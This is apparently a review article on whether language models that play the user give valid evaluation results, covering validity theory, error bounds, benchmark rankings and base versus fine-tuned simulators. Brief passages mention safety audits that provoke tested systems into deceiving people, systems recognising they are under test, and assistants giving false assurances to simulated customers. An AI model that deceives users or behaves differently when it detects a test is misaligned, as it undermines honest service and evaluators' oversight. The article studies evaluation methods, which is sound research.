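# The validity of using language models to simulate users in evaluation and interpretability datasets

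## Why models are used to play the user, and the terms needed

A user simulator is a language model, together with its instructions, that writes the user's side of a conversation. Researchers use simulators in place of people such as customers or patients to evaluate AI assistants over several turns. They also use them to write large sets of example conversations for studying what happens inside a model. In both cases, researchers assume that real users would have led them to the same conclusions. The tested system is the assistant, agent or model whose behaviour an evaluation measures. A synthetic conversation is one in which a model wrote the user's messages, whoever wrote the replies.

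A model playing the user can leave out difficulties that a person would present. In an invented example, a customer wants a shop's returns assistant to replace a kettle that arrived with a cracked lid. A person might open with "hi my kettle came broken". When the assistant requests the order number, the person types "dont have it on me, was like last tuesday? its the lid". A simulator with the same errand might open with "Hello! My electric kettle (order 48213) arrived with a cracked lid. I would like a replacement rather than a refund, please." When the assistant requests confirmation, the simulator writes "Yes, that's correct. Thank you so much for your help!" Only the first conversation tests whether the assistant can find an order by its date and whether it checks if the customer wants a refund or a new kettle.

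The example exaggerates a little, but controlled comparisons have found its main features. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared people and simulators on similar planning tasks, such as trips and recipes. Except in gift-buying, people more often worked step by step, while simulators more often requested a complete plan at once. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that simulators on customer-service tasks were too cooperative, too uniform in style and too quick to give all their details. Real messages can be vaguer than the kettle one. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) reproduces one that reads "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975", which contains no question.

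### Why someone has to play the user

An evaluation made of single questions does not need a simulated user, since the researcher can write the questions once and give them to every system. In a longer conversation, the user's later messages are harder to write in advance because they depend on the system's replies.

*User Simulation with Large Language Models for Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Davidson, Romeo and colleagues, 2023) explains why recordings of earlier conversations do not solve this problem. Suppose that in a recorded conversation, a restaurant-booking system asked for the day and the customer answered "Friday". A new system might reasonably ask for the number of guests first, but the next customer reply in the log would still be "Friday", which does not answer the question. The marking scheme may also count the new system's question as an error because it differs from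 the one in the log. A recording is adequate if the tested system writes only the next reply. In a longer test, somebody has to read each reply and respond to it.

People can play the user, but this takes many participants and hours of their time. Zhou and colleagues needed 451 participants to cover 165 customer-service tasks, with three people per task. A team that changes its assistant every week would have to recruit again each time, because the assistant's replies change and the previous week's conversations no longer apply. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, 146 participants spent two to three hours each and produced 2,124 conversations. The simulated half of the experiment produced another 1,856 conversations without taking any of the participants' time.

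A simulator also keeps the same range of behaviour from one test to the next, provided nobody changes the model or its instructions, although its wording varies because a language model picks its words partly at random. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) ran each of 65 tasks ten times with each of three simulators against one fixed assistant, which would be tedious for people. People also change with practice. The participants recruited by Wang and colleagues held 14.5 conversations each on average, and by the fourteenth a participant probably behaves somewhat differently than in the first.

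Privacy is another reason to simulate users. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, notes that companies that run assistants can look at real conversations but usually cannot share them with academics or safety organisations. Even small releases require care. *Sim4IA-Bench* (Kruff, Kreutz and colleagues, 2025), whose collection has 160 search sessions, describes a trade-off between publishing enough user data to check simulators and keeping the users anonymous.

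The best reason to simulate users may be to study rare situations. If something happens in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which reaches 95% when *n* is about 3/*p*. With a sample of roughly 100,000 conversations, Sheahan and Carroll could therefore expect to catch behaviours that occur in at least about 0.003% of them. Catching a situation that comes up once in a million conversations would take about three million recordings. A researcher can instead instruct a simulator to produce that situation a hundred times in an afternoon. This shows how the tested system behaves in the situation, but not how often the situation arises.

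None of this is evidence that simulated users resemble people. They would be just as cheap if they did not.

### From rules to prompted models

User simulation is older than today's language models. It developed around spoken dialogue systems, such as telephone services that book flights. Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006) explain why it was needed in *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques*. Developers wanted the part of the system that decides what to do next to learn by trial and error, a method known as reinforcement learning, which takes a great many conversations. One group was working with roughly 10⁸⁷ possible dialogue states, while the annotated collections of the time held around a thousand dialogues.

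Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed the first statistical simulator of this kind in 1997. It chose the user's next action from a table of probabilities, P(user action | last system action). Because the table ignored anything earlier, the simulated caller could give New York as the departure city and, one question later, as the destination. Later designers gave the simulator a goal to follow. Scheffler and Young mapped in advance every path a caller might take through a dialogue, and Pietquin made the probabilities depend on the caller's goal and on what the caller had already mentioned. Most of these simulators produced intentions ("give departure city") rather than sentences, so the question of whether they wrote like people rarely came up.

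*Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Schatzmann, Georgila and Young, 2005) tested whether three of the statistical models behaved like people, using a collection of 697 travel-booking dialogues. None reproduced the variety of human behaviour, and simple statistical measures were enough to tell the simulated dialogues from the real ones.

The simulator in *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (Li, Lipton and colleagues, 2016) combines rules with data. It plays a customer who wants cinema tickets. The customer's goal consists of constraints, such as the film, the date and the number of people, and things to find out. The program keeps the outstanding items in a stack, called an agenda, and adds or removes items as the conversation goes on. Hand-written templates turn the chosen action into a sentence, and a neural network trained on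 280 labelled dialogues covers actions that have no template. Li, Lipton and colleagues also warn that a system trained against a simulator learned from data can pick up the simulator's errors and loopholes, which makes the system's success rate look better than it should.

Around 2023, researchers began to replace the rules and the specially trained networks with prompts. A language model is a program that continues text, one word or piece of a word at a time, and a prompt is the text it is given to continue. *In-Context Learning User Simulators for Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (Terragni, Filipavicius and colleagues, 2023) includes its full prompt. The prompt describes the job, shows sample conversations between a customer and an assistant, states what the new customer wants, and ends with "CUSTOMER:", so that the natural continuation is the customer's next line. After each customer line,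 the system's reply and another "CUSTOMER:" are added to the end. This method requires no handwritten rules or new training, and switching the topic from trains to restaurants means changing a few lines of text.

Early simulators made by prompting language models were not clearly better than the older ones. In tests by Terragni and colleagues, an older agenda-based simulator reached all of its goals in 83% of dialogues, while the best prompted model, GPT-3.5, did so in 30%. The comparison favors the agenda-based simulator because its stock phrases suited the booking system exactly. Davidson and colleagues argued that a simulator should succeed about as often as people do with the same system, not as often as possible. To measure the human rate, they had eight people hold 1,165 conversations with two booking systems. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023), a survey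 of the field, also records a failure specific to the early prompted simulators, in which simulator and system could get stuck, each repeating its last message to the other.

Zhou and colleagues report that the method has since spread to software engineering, clinical diagnosis and social interaction. Kruff and colleagues observe that simulators have become much easier to build but not correspondingly easier to check.

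### Base models and assistants

Most of the models that play the user were trained by companies to play the assistant. Developers first train a model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which can continue a forum post, a recipe or a complaint in roughly the manner of the original but has no particular tendency to be helpful. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. If the examples show an assistant answering requests well, the result is an assistant-tuned model. Developers often then train the model on human preferences between answers. ChatGPT and its competitors are assistant-tuned models.

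An assistant-tuned model has learned to be thorough, orderly and agreeable, and prompting it to play a customer does not remove those habits. Naous and colleagues instead fine-tuned a base model on the user's half of real conversations to make a simulator called UserLM-8b. They print three of its conversations about one small programming task next to three from GPT-4o, an assistant-tuned model prompted to play the user. The GPT-4o versions follow the task description closely and resemble one another. UserLM-8b varies its vocabulary. For example, one simulated user wants the program to "ignore" some numbers, while another wants it to "keep" the rest. The difference comes from the choice of simulator alone, because the task, the list of requirements and the assistant were the same throughout.

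### What the synthetic conversations are for

Synthetic conversations serve at least three purposes, and a flaw in the user's messages does different damage in each.

In an agent benchmark with a live simulated user, the tested system uses tools to complete a task for a person played by the simulator. In Sierra's τ-bench, the simulator plays an airline or shop customer, and a program then checks whether the database ended up in the right state. The benchmark reports a success rate, which an over-helpful simulated customer can raise.

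In an automated safety audit, such as one run with Anthropic's tool Petri, a model writes the user's messages and steers the conversation towards situations in which the tested system might deceive someone or assist with something harmful. The researcher wants to know whether the system misbehaves at all, and what provokes it. Unrealistic user messages matter much less for finding a failure that could happen than for estimating how often it will. They also matter if the system can tell from them that it is being tested.

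Labelled conversations for training probes serve research into the inside of a model, and they need a little more explanation. As a language model processes text, it turns each word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers and recalculates that list at every one of its layers. These intermediate numbers are its activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text or situation from them. In the simplest version the probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

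P(label | *h*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

where *h* is the list of activations and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. If the probe does well on conversations it has not seen, the activations carry information about the property, and the probe may become a detector for it.

Training a probe requires many conversations with known labels, which simulators can produce. In Chen and colleagues' user-attribute dataset, for example, a model wrote conversations for users with stated characteristics, so the instruction supplied the label. Labelling real conversations would require asking the users or guessing. But a probe learns whatever separates the labelled groups, even if that isn't the characteristic the researcher meant to detect. If the simulator makes every elderly user mention grandchildren, a probe that detects only those mentions will score very well.

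### WildChat, and whom it leaves out

To study how simulated users differ from real ones, many researchers compare them with the users in WildChat, a dataset of real chatbot conversations. Zhao and colleagues collected it by offering free access to two chatbots, one built on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4, through Hugging Face Spaces, a site that hosts demonstrations of AI models. Visitors needed no account, but they had to agree twice to the collection and publication of what they typed. The public release covers April 2023 to the end of April 2024 and holds 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. About three-quarters of the conversations used GPT-3.5, and only 41% have more than one exchange.

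The collection contains 68 languages, and only 53% of the exchanges are in English. The largest shares of users were in the United States (22%), Russia (16%) and China (10%). Other parts of the world are poorly represented, and Spanish accounts for less than 3% of exchanges, less than French.

Zhao and colleagues list the selection effects they worried about. Visitors to Hugging Face probably work with computers more than most people do, links on Reddit brought in members of particular forums, and anonymity may have attracted users with something to hide. The concern about anonymity is consistent with the data, since at least one of two automatic filters flagged over 10% of user messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content. The effect of Hugging Face's audience is less evident in a sample that the team sorted by topic, where coding made up 7% and help with creative writing 62%.

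Raw counts like these need careful interpretation because some of the traffic is not ordinary conversation. Naous and colleagues found one prompt template in as many as 81,196 conversations, about a sixth of their initial English conversations. They removed it and other near-duplicates before training. Anyone who compares a simulator with the unfiltered data is partly comparing it with that template.

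WildChat also leaves out people who would not publish their conversations, so it presumably lacks much of what users type about their health, money or employer. It is also dated, because its users were talking to models from 2023 and early 2024. Sheahan and Carroll note that it contains little of the work people now give to agents, which use tools over many steps. In their sample, 3% of conversations consisted of only a greeting.

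A later and larger release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025 but adds less evidence about recent behaviour than its dates suggest. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, reports huge spikes in daily conversations and addresses late in the period, and much of this activity was not conversation. The study's main remedy was to discard everything from September 2024 onwards.

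## Deciding what the simulated conversations have to get right

How closely simulated conversations need to resemble real ones, and so whether they are valid, depends on what a researcher wants to conclude from them. Suppose a team runs a thousand simulated customers through the kettle shop's returns assistant, and in one conversation the assistant promises a refund that the shop's rules forbid. The team can conclude that the assistant can make such promises, but not that one in a thousand real customers will get one.

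Psychologists already took this view of their own tests in 1955, when Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) quotes them and applies the same view to AI evaluation. Its example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The system's score is fair evidence that it can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but weak evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert, because that conclusion goes much further beyond what the score measures.

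Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the quality it is supposed to capture. A benchmark of how well assistants deal with customers lacks it if the simulated customers never leave anything out, because it then measures how well assistants carry out complete orders. External validity is the degree to which a result holds in other settings, such as with real customers or in a different shop. According to Salaudeen and colleagues, when a conclusion concerns something that researchers could measure directly, but they measured something else, what matters most is criterion validity, the degree to which their measurement predicts the thing they could have measured. A success rate with people can be measured directly, so a simulator that reliably predicted it would be good enough for that purpose, even if its messages sounded nothing like a person's.

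*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies this approach strictly to AI safety studies, classing a claim as speculative if the evidence is insufficient on any one of the kinds of validity it considers. That standard seems right for simulated users too, since very lifelike messages can't make up for a score that measures the wrong thing.

### Five conclusions and their demands

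Researchers draw at least five kinds of conclusion from simulated conversations. For the returns assistant, they might be:

- A failure can occur: the assistant can promise a forbidden refund.
- System A beats system B: the new version handles returns better than the old one.
- A system succeeds at a given rate: the assistant resolves 70% of returns.
- A failure has a given frequency in use: the assistant promises a forbidden refund in one real conversation out of 2,000.
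- A probe reads a given property: a probe on the model's activations can tell whether the customer is elderly.

Showing that a failure can occur demands the least. The tested system receives only text, and if a person typed the same messages in the same setting, the system would be just as likely to fail. One conversation is enough, provided that a person might plausibly have written the user's side and that somebody has confirmed the failure. (An automatic marker can be wrong, and a forbidden refund may turn out to be allowed.)

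Showing that a failure does not occur is much harder than showing that it does. *AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) compared real users' search queries with those of a prompted simulator. In one collection, the real users' queries retrieved nothing relevant on 86% of turns. The simulator's queries found something relevant on 57% of those turns, so a team that relied on the simulator would have missed those failures.

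The frequency of a failure in use demands the most, because it depends on how often each situation arises as well as on what the system does in it:

frequency = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*r*ₖ

where *w* is the share of real conversations in which a situation arises and *r* is the failure rate in that situation. Say the assistant promises a forbidden refund in 20% of conversations with customers who threaten legal action, and never otherwise. If one real customer in 400 makes such a threat, the frequency is 0.20 × 1/400, or one in 2,000. If half of the simulated customers make one, because the researcher wanted to study angry customers, the failure turns up in 10% of the simulated conversations. That is 200 times too often, even if every message is indistinguishable from a person's. The simulator can help to estimate *r*, but *w* has to come from records of real use.

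A conclusion about a probe may require less realistic conversations. In the earlier grandchildren example, suppose that 95% of simulated elderly users mention grandchildren and 5% of younger ones do. With equal numbers in each group, a probe that detects only those mentions is right 95% of the time. Among real users the figures might be 10% and 3%, and the same probe would be right about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The probe lacks discriminant validity, which Salaudeen and colleagues define as the ability to tell apart things that should be distinct. To get it, a researcher may want both groups of simulated users to mention grandchildren equally often, even if real users don't. Testing whether the probe then works on real users still requires real conversations.

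### How far off a success rate can be

When simulated conversations are used to estimate a success rate, the system's average score with simulated users must be within a chosen tolerance of its average score with people (Bernard and Balog, 2024, *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*). The acceptable tolerance depends on the decision the success rate will inform.

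One way to guarantee this would be to make the simulated conversations so similar to real ones that no score could differ much. The natural measure of similarity here is the total variation distance. Let P(*x*) be the probability of a conversation *x* when people play the user and Q(*x*) its probability when the simulator does. The distance is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(*x*) − Q(*x*)|

with the sum running over all possible conversations. It is also the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event, such as "the user mentions an order number". It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no conversation in common. A difference between the conversations in a dataset and those about which a researcher draws a conclusion is known as distribution shift, and the total variation distance is one measure of its size.

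For any score *f*(*x*) between 0 and 1,

|average score under Q − average score under P| ≤ TV(P, Q).

The difference between the averages is the sum of *f*(*x*) × (Q(*x*) − P(*x*)). It is largest when the score is 1 for every conversation that is more likely with the simulator than with people and 0 for all the others, and it then equals the distance. So if the distance is 0.08 and the system succeeds in 70% of simulated conversations, it succeeds in between 62% and 78% of conversations with people.

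Nobody can compute this distance directly for whole conversations, but it is possible to reason from single messages. Suppose that, whatever has come before, the distance between the simulator's next message and a person's next message is at most ε. Then over a conversation with *T* user turns,

TV(P, Q) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^*T*.

To see why, suppose we run a real and a simulated conversation side by side. While they are identical, we can draw the next user message in each so that the two match with probability at least 1 − ε. If they match, the tested system receives the same text in both conversations, and we can use the same reply from it in both. The conversations are therefore still identical after *T* turns with probability at least (1 − ε)^*T*, and their scores can differ only if the conversations do. Mathematicians call this method coupling, and *On the effect of perturbation of conditional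 probabilities in total variation* (2013) applies it to such sequences in general.

Small differences at each turn add up quickly. With ε = 0.05 and *T* = 10, the bound is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. Even if a simulator came within 5% of human behaviour at every turn, which would be very hard to achieve, a measured success rate of 70% would guarantee only that the rate with people is at least about 30%. Guaranteeing an error of at most five points over ten turns would require an ε of about 0.005.

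Existing simulators are nowhere near that. Zhou and colleagues found that 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages as a simulated customer were polite, compared with 15.3% of messages from people. If single messages differed by that much throughout a conversation, the ten-turn bound would be 0.98, which excludes almost nothing. But the agent's success rate was 63.6% with people and at most 77.8% with the general-purpose simulators, so the actual error was far smaller than the bound.

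The gap arises because the bound covers the worst case, in which every difference in the messages pushes the score the same way. Some differences, such as politeness, probably have little effect on whether an airline's database ends up in the right state. The distances for single messages may also add up more slowly than in the worst case. Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, studied the case in which turns are independent. For some distributions, the total then grows roughly with the square root of the number of turns, which in the example would put it nearer 0.16 than 0.40 (up to a constant factor). Turns in a conversation are not independent, so this is only an illustration, not a better bound.

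A simulator's resemblance to real users doesn't guarantee an accurate success rate unless the resemblance is nearly perfect, and a lack of resemblance doesn't mean the rate is wrong. A simulator that behaves more like users can even predict the success rate less accurately. Bernard and Balog tested simple statistical simulators that picked each action at random, with probabilities taken from recorded dialogues. They measured how closely each simulator's behaviour matched a reference group of users and how well it predicted an agent's success rate. In one case, the simulator that was closer on both measures of behaviour missed the success rate by 0.80, while a less similar one missed it by 0.20. This shows that the two goals can diverge, but it doesn't establish how often they do, because the success labels came from a formula with somewhat arbitrary weights rather than from users.

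A researcher who wants to estimate a rate therefore has to compare the simulated rate with the rate among real users. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept a retail agent fixed and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. Comparisons with participants in the United States showed errors in both directions. On tasks that the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time. Some of this difference probably comes from how the tasks were sorted, because the team graded each task's difficulty on only five simulated runs, and five failures may have been partly bad luck. Still, if the errors do run in both directions, subtracting a fixed number of points from every simulated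 rate will not correct them. It is better to correct the rates statistically, using a sample of human conversations.

### When a ranking survives

A comparison between two systems can tolerate large errors, as long as they are similar for both. Let the true scores be *s*_A and *s*_B, with A the better system, and let *b*_A and *b*_B be the amounts that simulation adds to each. The simulated gap is

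(*s*_A − *s*_B) + (*b*_A − *b*_B)

and the order survives if *b*_B − *b*_A is smaller than *s*_A − *s*_B. In words, the difference between the two biases must be smaller than the true gap. (If the difference favours the better system, the order survives in any case, but the gap looks too wide.)

Suppose A and B have true scores of 0.60 and 0.55. A simulator with biases of +0.10 for A and +0.12 for B gives them 0.70 and 0.67, so A still ranks first. A simulator with biases of +0.05 and +0.15 gives them 0.65 and 0.70, so B ranks first. The second simulator reverses the order even though its average bias is slightly smaller (0.10 against 0.11), so a simulator with a smaller average error can be worse for ranking.

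A correct ranking is not evidence that the rates are correct. Bernard and Balog give the example of two agents whose true scores are 0.1 and 0.2. One simulator estimates them at 0.15 and 0.25, another at 0.05 and 0.8. Both rank the agents correctly, but the second estimates the better agent's score at four times its true value.

Search experiments by Zerhoudi and colleagues had a similar result. They had their simulator rate the passages found by twelve search systems, then compared the resulting ranking of the systems with one based on relevance judgments from NIST, the American standards institute. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones, was 0.66, 0.91 and 0.91 over three yearly collections. But the default simulator made search look much better than it was for real users. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, it scored one system at about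 0.15, while the score for real users was about 0.02, so a team using the simulator with a launch threshold of 0.05 would have launched a system that fell short of it.

The two results come from different parts of the simulator, though. The ranking came from its judgments of the passages and held up even without a description of the user, while the inflated score came from the queries it wrote. The experiment is good evidence that a language model can judge search results, but weaker evidence about whether its imitation of a user can rank anything. The ranking was also less dependable for similar systems. Among the six most similar, τ fell to 0.33 in the 2023 collection, although it stayed at 0.87 in the 2024 one.

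How human a simulator looks is a poor guide to whether it ranks systems correctly. *SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested simulators that click on search results, using ten artificial search systems of graded quality. ItIncluded a common check of realism, the two-sample classifier test, which trains a classifier to tell simulated sessions from real ones. Over 48 runs, success on this test had almost no correlation with correct rankings (0.09). On one collection, the simulator that the classifier detected most easily ranked the systems best, with a τ of 0.96. A simulator that clicked by position alone, regardless of what the results contained, was harder to detect and produced a useless ranking (−0.07). To rank systems correctly, a simulated user has to react to the quality of what the system does. This should also hold for chat, though the exact figures may not carry over because these simulators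 wrote no conversations.

### Why a live simulator can favour one system

With a fixed set of questions, every system receives the same user messages. The questions may still be too easy, which may help some systems more than others.

With a live simulator it is not, because each message depends on the tested system's last reply. The probability of a conversation is a product over its turns:

P(conversation) = Π U(message | everything so far) × S(reply | everything so far, message)

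where U describes the user and S the system. Replacing the person with a simulator changes only U. But the system's replies determine which situations U has to handle, so a flaw in the simulator can come up constantly with one system and never with another.

In the returns assistant example, the biases of +0.05 and +0.15 might arise because version A can find an order by its date, while version B needs the order number. Real customers often don't have the number to hand, and B fails them. The simulated customer gives it in the opening message. Simulation helps both versions a little by making customers clear and cooperative, but it helps B much more because it removes B's weakness. A simulated customer who accepts any assurance that the problem is solved would likewise favour whichever system gives false assurances more often.

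*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of the same problem in experiments generally. A measure that captures the right quality under one condition may not capture it under another, so researchers need to test whether it does.

Existing checks on simulators can miss this kind of bias. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) instructed a simulated user to excuse one agent's errors and accept its imperfect work. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of four existing sets of checks, adapted to the task, detected it. Comparing the simulated ranking with a reference ranking detected it, but the reference wasn't wholly independent of models because a language model had labelled the user reactions it was based on.

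In another test, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues ended simulated sessions before the user could inspect the work and request corrections. This improved some measures of resemblance to real users, because the simulator had otherwise talked for longer than people do. The team also scored six simulators on ranking agents, matching the behaviour of users as a group and matching individual users, and none came first on all three.

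The most direct way to check a simulated ranking is to have people use the competing systems as well. Zhou and colleagues, in their customer-service study, recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation and then giving people a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes easy and hard cases. The researchers should report whether the ranking stays the same. Running several simulators helps show that a result doesn't depend on one model or prompt, but the simulators may share flaws, so their agreement can't replace the human check.

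The table matches each conclusion to what has to hold and to the checks it needs.

| Conclusion | What has to hold | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| A failure can occur | A person might plausibly have sent these messages in this setting | Read the conversation and confirm the failure; repeat it; look for signs that the system recognised a test |
| System A beats system B | The difference between the two biases is smaller than the true gap | Have people use both systems on a sample of tasks; try several simulators; treat near-ties as undecided |
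| A system succeeds at a given rate | The simulated rate is within a stated tolerance of the rate with people | Compare the two rates by task difficulty and user group; correct the simulated rate with a human sample |
| A failure has a given frequency in use | The failure rate in each situation and the share of each situation are both right | Take the shares from records of real use; check failure rates on real conversations; confirm failures by hand |
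| A probe reads a given property | No other difference between the labelled groups explains the probe's success | See whether the wording alone gives away the label; test the probe on real conversations with known labels |

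## Choosing a model and instructions for the user's side

Teams usually simulate users by prompting an assistant model. A team that has real conversations can also prompt a base model with some of them, fine-tune a model on the users' messages, or extract descriptions of individual users and add these to the assistant model's prompt.

### Prompting an assistant model

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) gives an assistant model a typical prompt, which includes the line "As a user, avoid being too detailed in your responses". Prompting a model this way needs no human data.

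Assistant models are also fairly good at conveying a task. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) tested simulators on 2,000 tasks taken from real chats, divided each task into up to seven pieces of information, and counted how many pieces reached the assistant. Six prompted assistants conveyed between 77% and 86% on average, while UserLM-8b, the simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages, conveyed 64%. When a task can't be completed without a particular detail, such as the reference number for a booking, conveying that detail matters more than sounding human.

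But they don't sound human. The best of the six, GPT-5.6-Sol, passed as human on at least one of three AI-text detectors in only 10.2% of its conversations. It used 83 words per piece of information, while people used 34. Two other prompted assistants the team examined put 70–77% of the task into the first message, compared with 56% for people.

Better prompts and larger models have helped less than one might hope. Naous and colleagues instructed their prompted simulators to write short messages, spread information over several of them and make occasional typos. The detector Pangram still gave GPT-4o's opening messages an average human-authorship score of 3%, compared with 90% for real users' messages. GPT-4o was also worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini at ending conversations, staying in the user's role and keeping to its goal.

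### Why assistant training works against the role

Assistant training rewards complete, polite and cooperative text, which makes a message like "dont have it on me, was like last tuesday? its the lid" less likely. Prompting the model to play the user only partly reverses this.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe the effect with a formula. The probability of the next message is a sum over all the people who might be writing it:

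P(message | context) = Σ P(speaker | context) × P(message | speaker, context)

A "speaker" here is a person in a particular state, such as an impatient student. A base model learned from text by a vast number of people, so it has to spread its probability over many speakers. Assistant training aims for one consistent voice, which puts most of the probability on a single speaker. A prompt can then change this speaker's goals, but has much less effect on which speaker the model simulates.

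In one example, the user has a private list of wishes for a day out, including outdoor seating because of COVID, and the other party opens by asking how the user is. The human participant and the base model both answered that they were alright. The assistant-tuned version immediately asked for COVID-friendly recommendations with outdoor seating. Across model families, assistant-tuned simulators stated 2.8 to 6.6 wishes per message, while people stated 0.9. Part of that gap arose because the automatic annotator more easily recognised wishes that repeated the list's wording, as the assistant-tuned models tended to do.

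A model playing the user can also revert completely to the assistant role. Naous and colleagues had the simulated user ask a multiple-choice question, then had the assistant say it didn't know and ask the user for the answer. A person who asked because they didn't know would have little to offer, but GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer in about 61% of 2,000 such conversations.

### Showing real conversations to a base model

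Researchers can avoid the effects of assistant training by simulating users with a base model, which hasn't had that training. They give the model a transcript, perhaps with earlier messages by the same person, and it writes the user's next line. Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with their assistant-tuned versions this way, drawing eight continuations for each conversation. They scored the results with MAUVE, which compares two collections of text and reaches 1 when they are statistically indistinguishable. On Reddit threads and two sets of chatbot conversations, including WildChat, the larger base models scored 0.95–0.97, and the assistant-tuned versions scored substantially lower.

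A base model needs something to continue, though. Naous and colleagues measured perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log P(word | everything before it))

where *N* is the number of words (strictly, words and pieces of words). A perplexity of 5 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among five equally likely words. On real WildChat users' messages, the base version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters scored 48.1 and the assistant-tuned version 21.4, so the base model predicted real users *worse*. The two studies probably disagree because Naous and colleagues included opening messages, with only a description of the user's goal to go on, while Kang and colleagues always supplied at least one message from each side. A researcher who wants a base model to start conversations should therefore put several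 complete examples in front of it.

Base models are also harder to control. They sometimes produce unrelated text, lose track of what the user wanted in a long conversation, or write something offensive, though the last may be realistic for a simulated user. Kang and colleagues propose a "tandem" in which the base model drafts several candidate messages and an assistant model picks one but cannot edit it. On booking conversations between people, the tandem matched the human order of requests and answers more closely than any single model they list. The assistant's choices still need checking, because always picking the most polite candidate would bring back the original problem.

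Examples can help an assistant model too. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi and Goldman (2026) gave Google's Gemini similar human shopping conversations at every turn and compared it with a version that had only behavioural instructions. They then tested both with a shopping assistant deliberately made confusing and unhelpful. The version with only instructions stayed polite and patient. The version with examples showed more frustration and rejected more suggestions, as people did, although all its examples came from conversations with a good assistant.

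### Fine-tuning on users' messages

Naous and colleagues went further and changed the model itself, training UserLM-8b to simulate users. They first had GPT-4o summarise what the user wanted in each of their WildChat conversations. UserLM-8b then learned to write each user message from that summary and the conversation so far, whereas an assistant learns to write the replies. A conversation with three user messages yields four training examples, one for each message and one in which the correct output is a marker that ends the conversation. The 343,951 training conversations yielded 1,047,930 examples. No user appeared in both the training and test sets.

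The summaries are deliberately vague. They give only the general aim, which lets a researcher steer the simulator towards a task but leaves the simulator to choose the wording and the order of the details. If a summary spelled out every detail, the simulator would only have to copy it.

UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 4.3 on WildChat messages from new users. On PRISM, a separate collection of conversations between people and chatbots, its perplexity was 7.4, compared with 36.3 for the assistant-tuned Llama of the same size. Six further tests compared its behaviour with that of GPT-4o in the user's role, using human figures from PRISM.

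| Test | GPT-4o as user | UserLM-8b | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words between opening messages | 74.4% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| Words shared with the description of the goal | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Ending the conversation where the real user did (F1 score, maximum 100) | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| Pangram's average score for human authorship | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Staying in the user's role when the assistant asks for the answer | 38.9% | 94.0% | – |
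| Keeping to the goal when the assistant suggests something else | 71.0% | 94.7% | – |

The starting model also mattered. When the team fine-tuned the assistant-tuned Llama on the same conversations, Pangram's score was 57% instead of 80%, so some of the assistant's style remained after training on a million examples of users.

A fine-tuned model doesn't have to be large to simulate users well. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) found that models with at most a billion parameters could imitate a company's real customers well after fine-tuning. Conversations from a prompted GPT-4o-mini scored very low on realism with both human judges and a classifier. Some of the human judges didn't know enough about technical support to notice an implausible fault.

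Suh and colleagues tested simulators by their usefulness for training. They trained copies of one assistant with different simulators, all built on the same model, and had 283 people compare the results. People preferred the assistant trained with a role-playing model to the untrained original in 51% of comparisons, which is no better than chance, and the one trained with a simulator fine-tuned on WildChat in 58%. In a larger automatic comparison, enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the assistant's win rate over the original from 68% to 75%, while enlarging the role-playing one made little difference. This is good evidence that the fine-tuned simulator exposes an assistant to something role-players leave out, but it doesn't show that a score measured with the simulator is accurate.

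### What the fall in assistants' scores means

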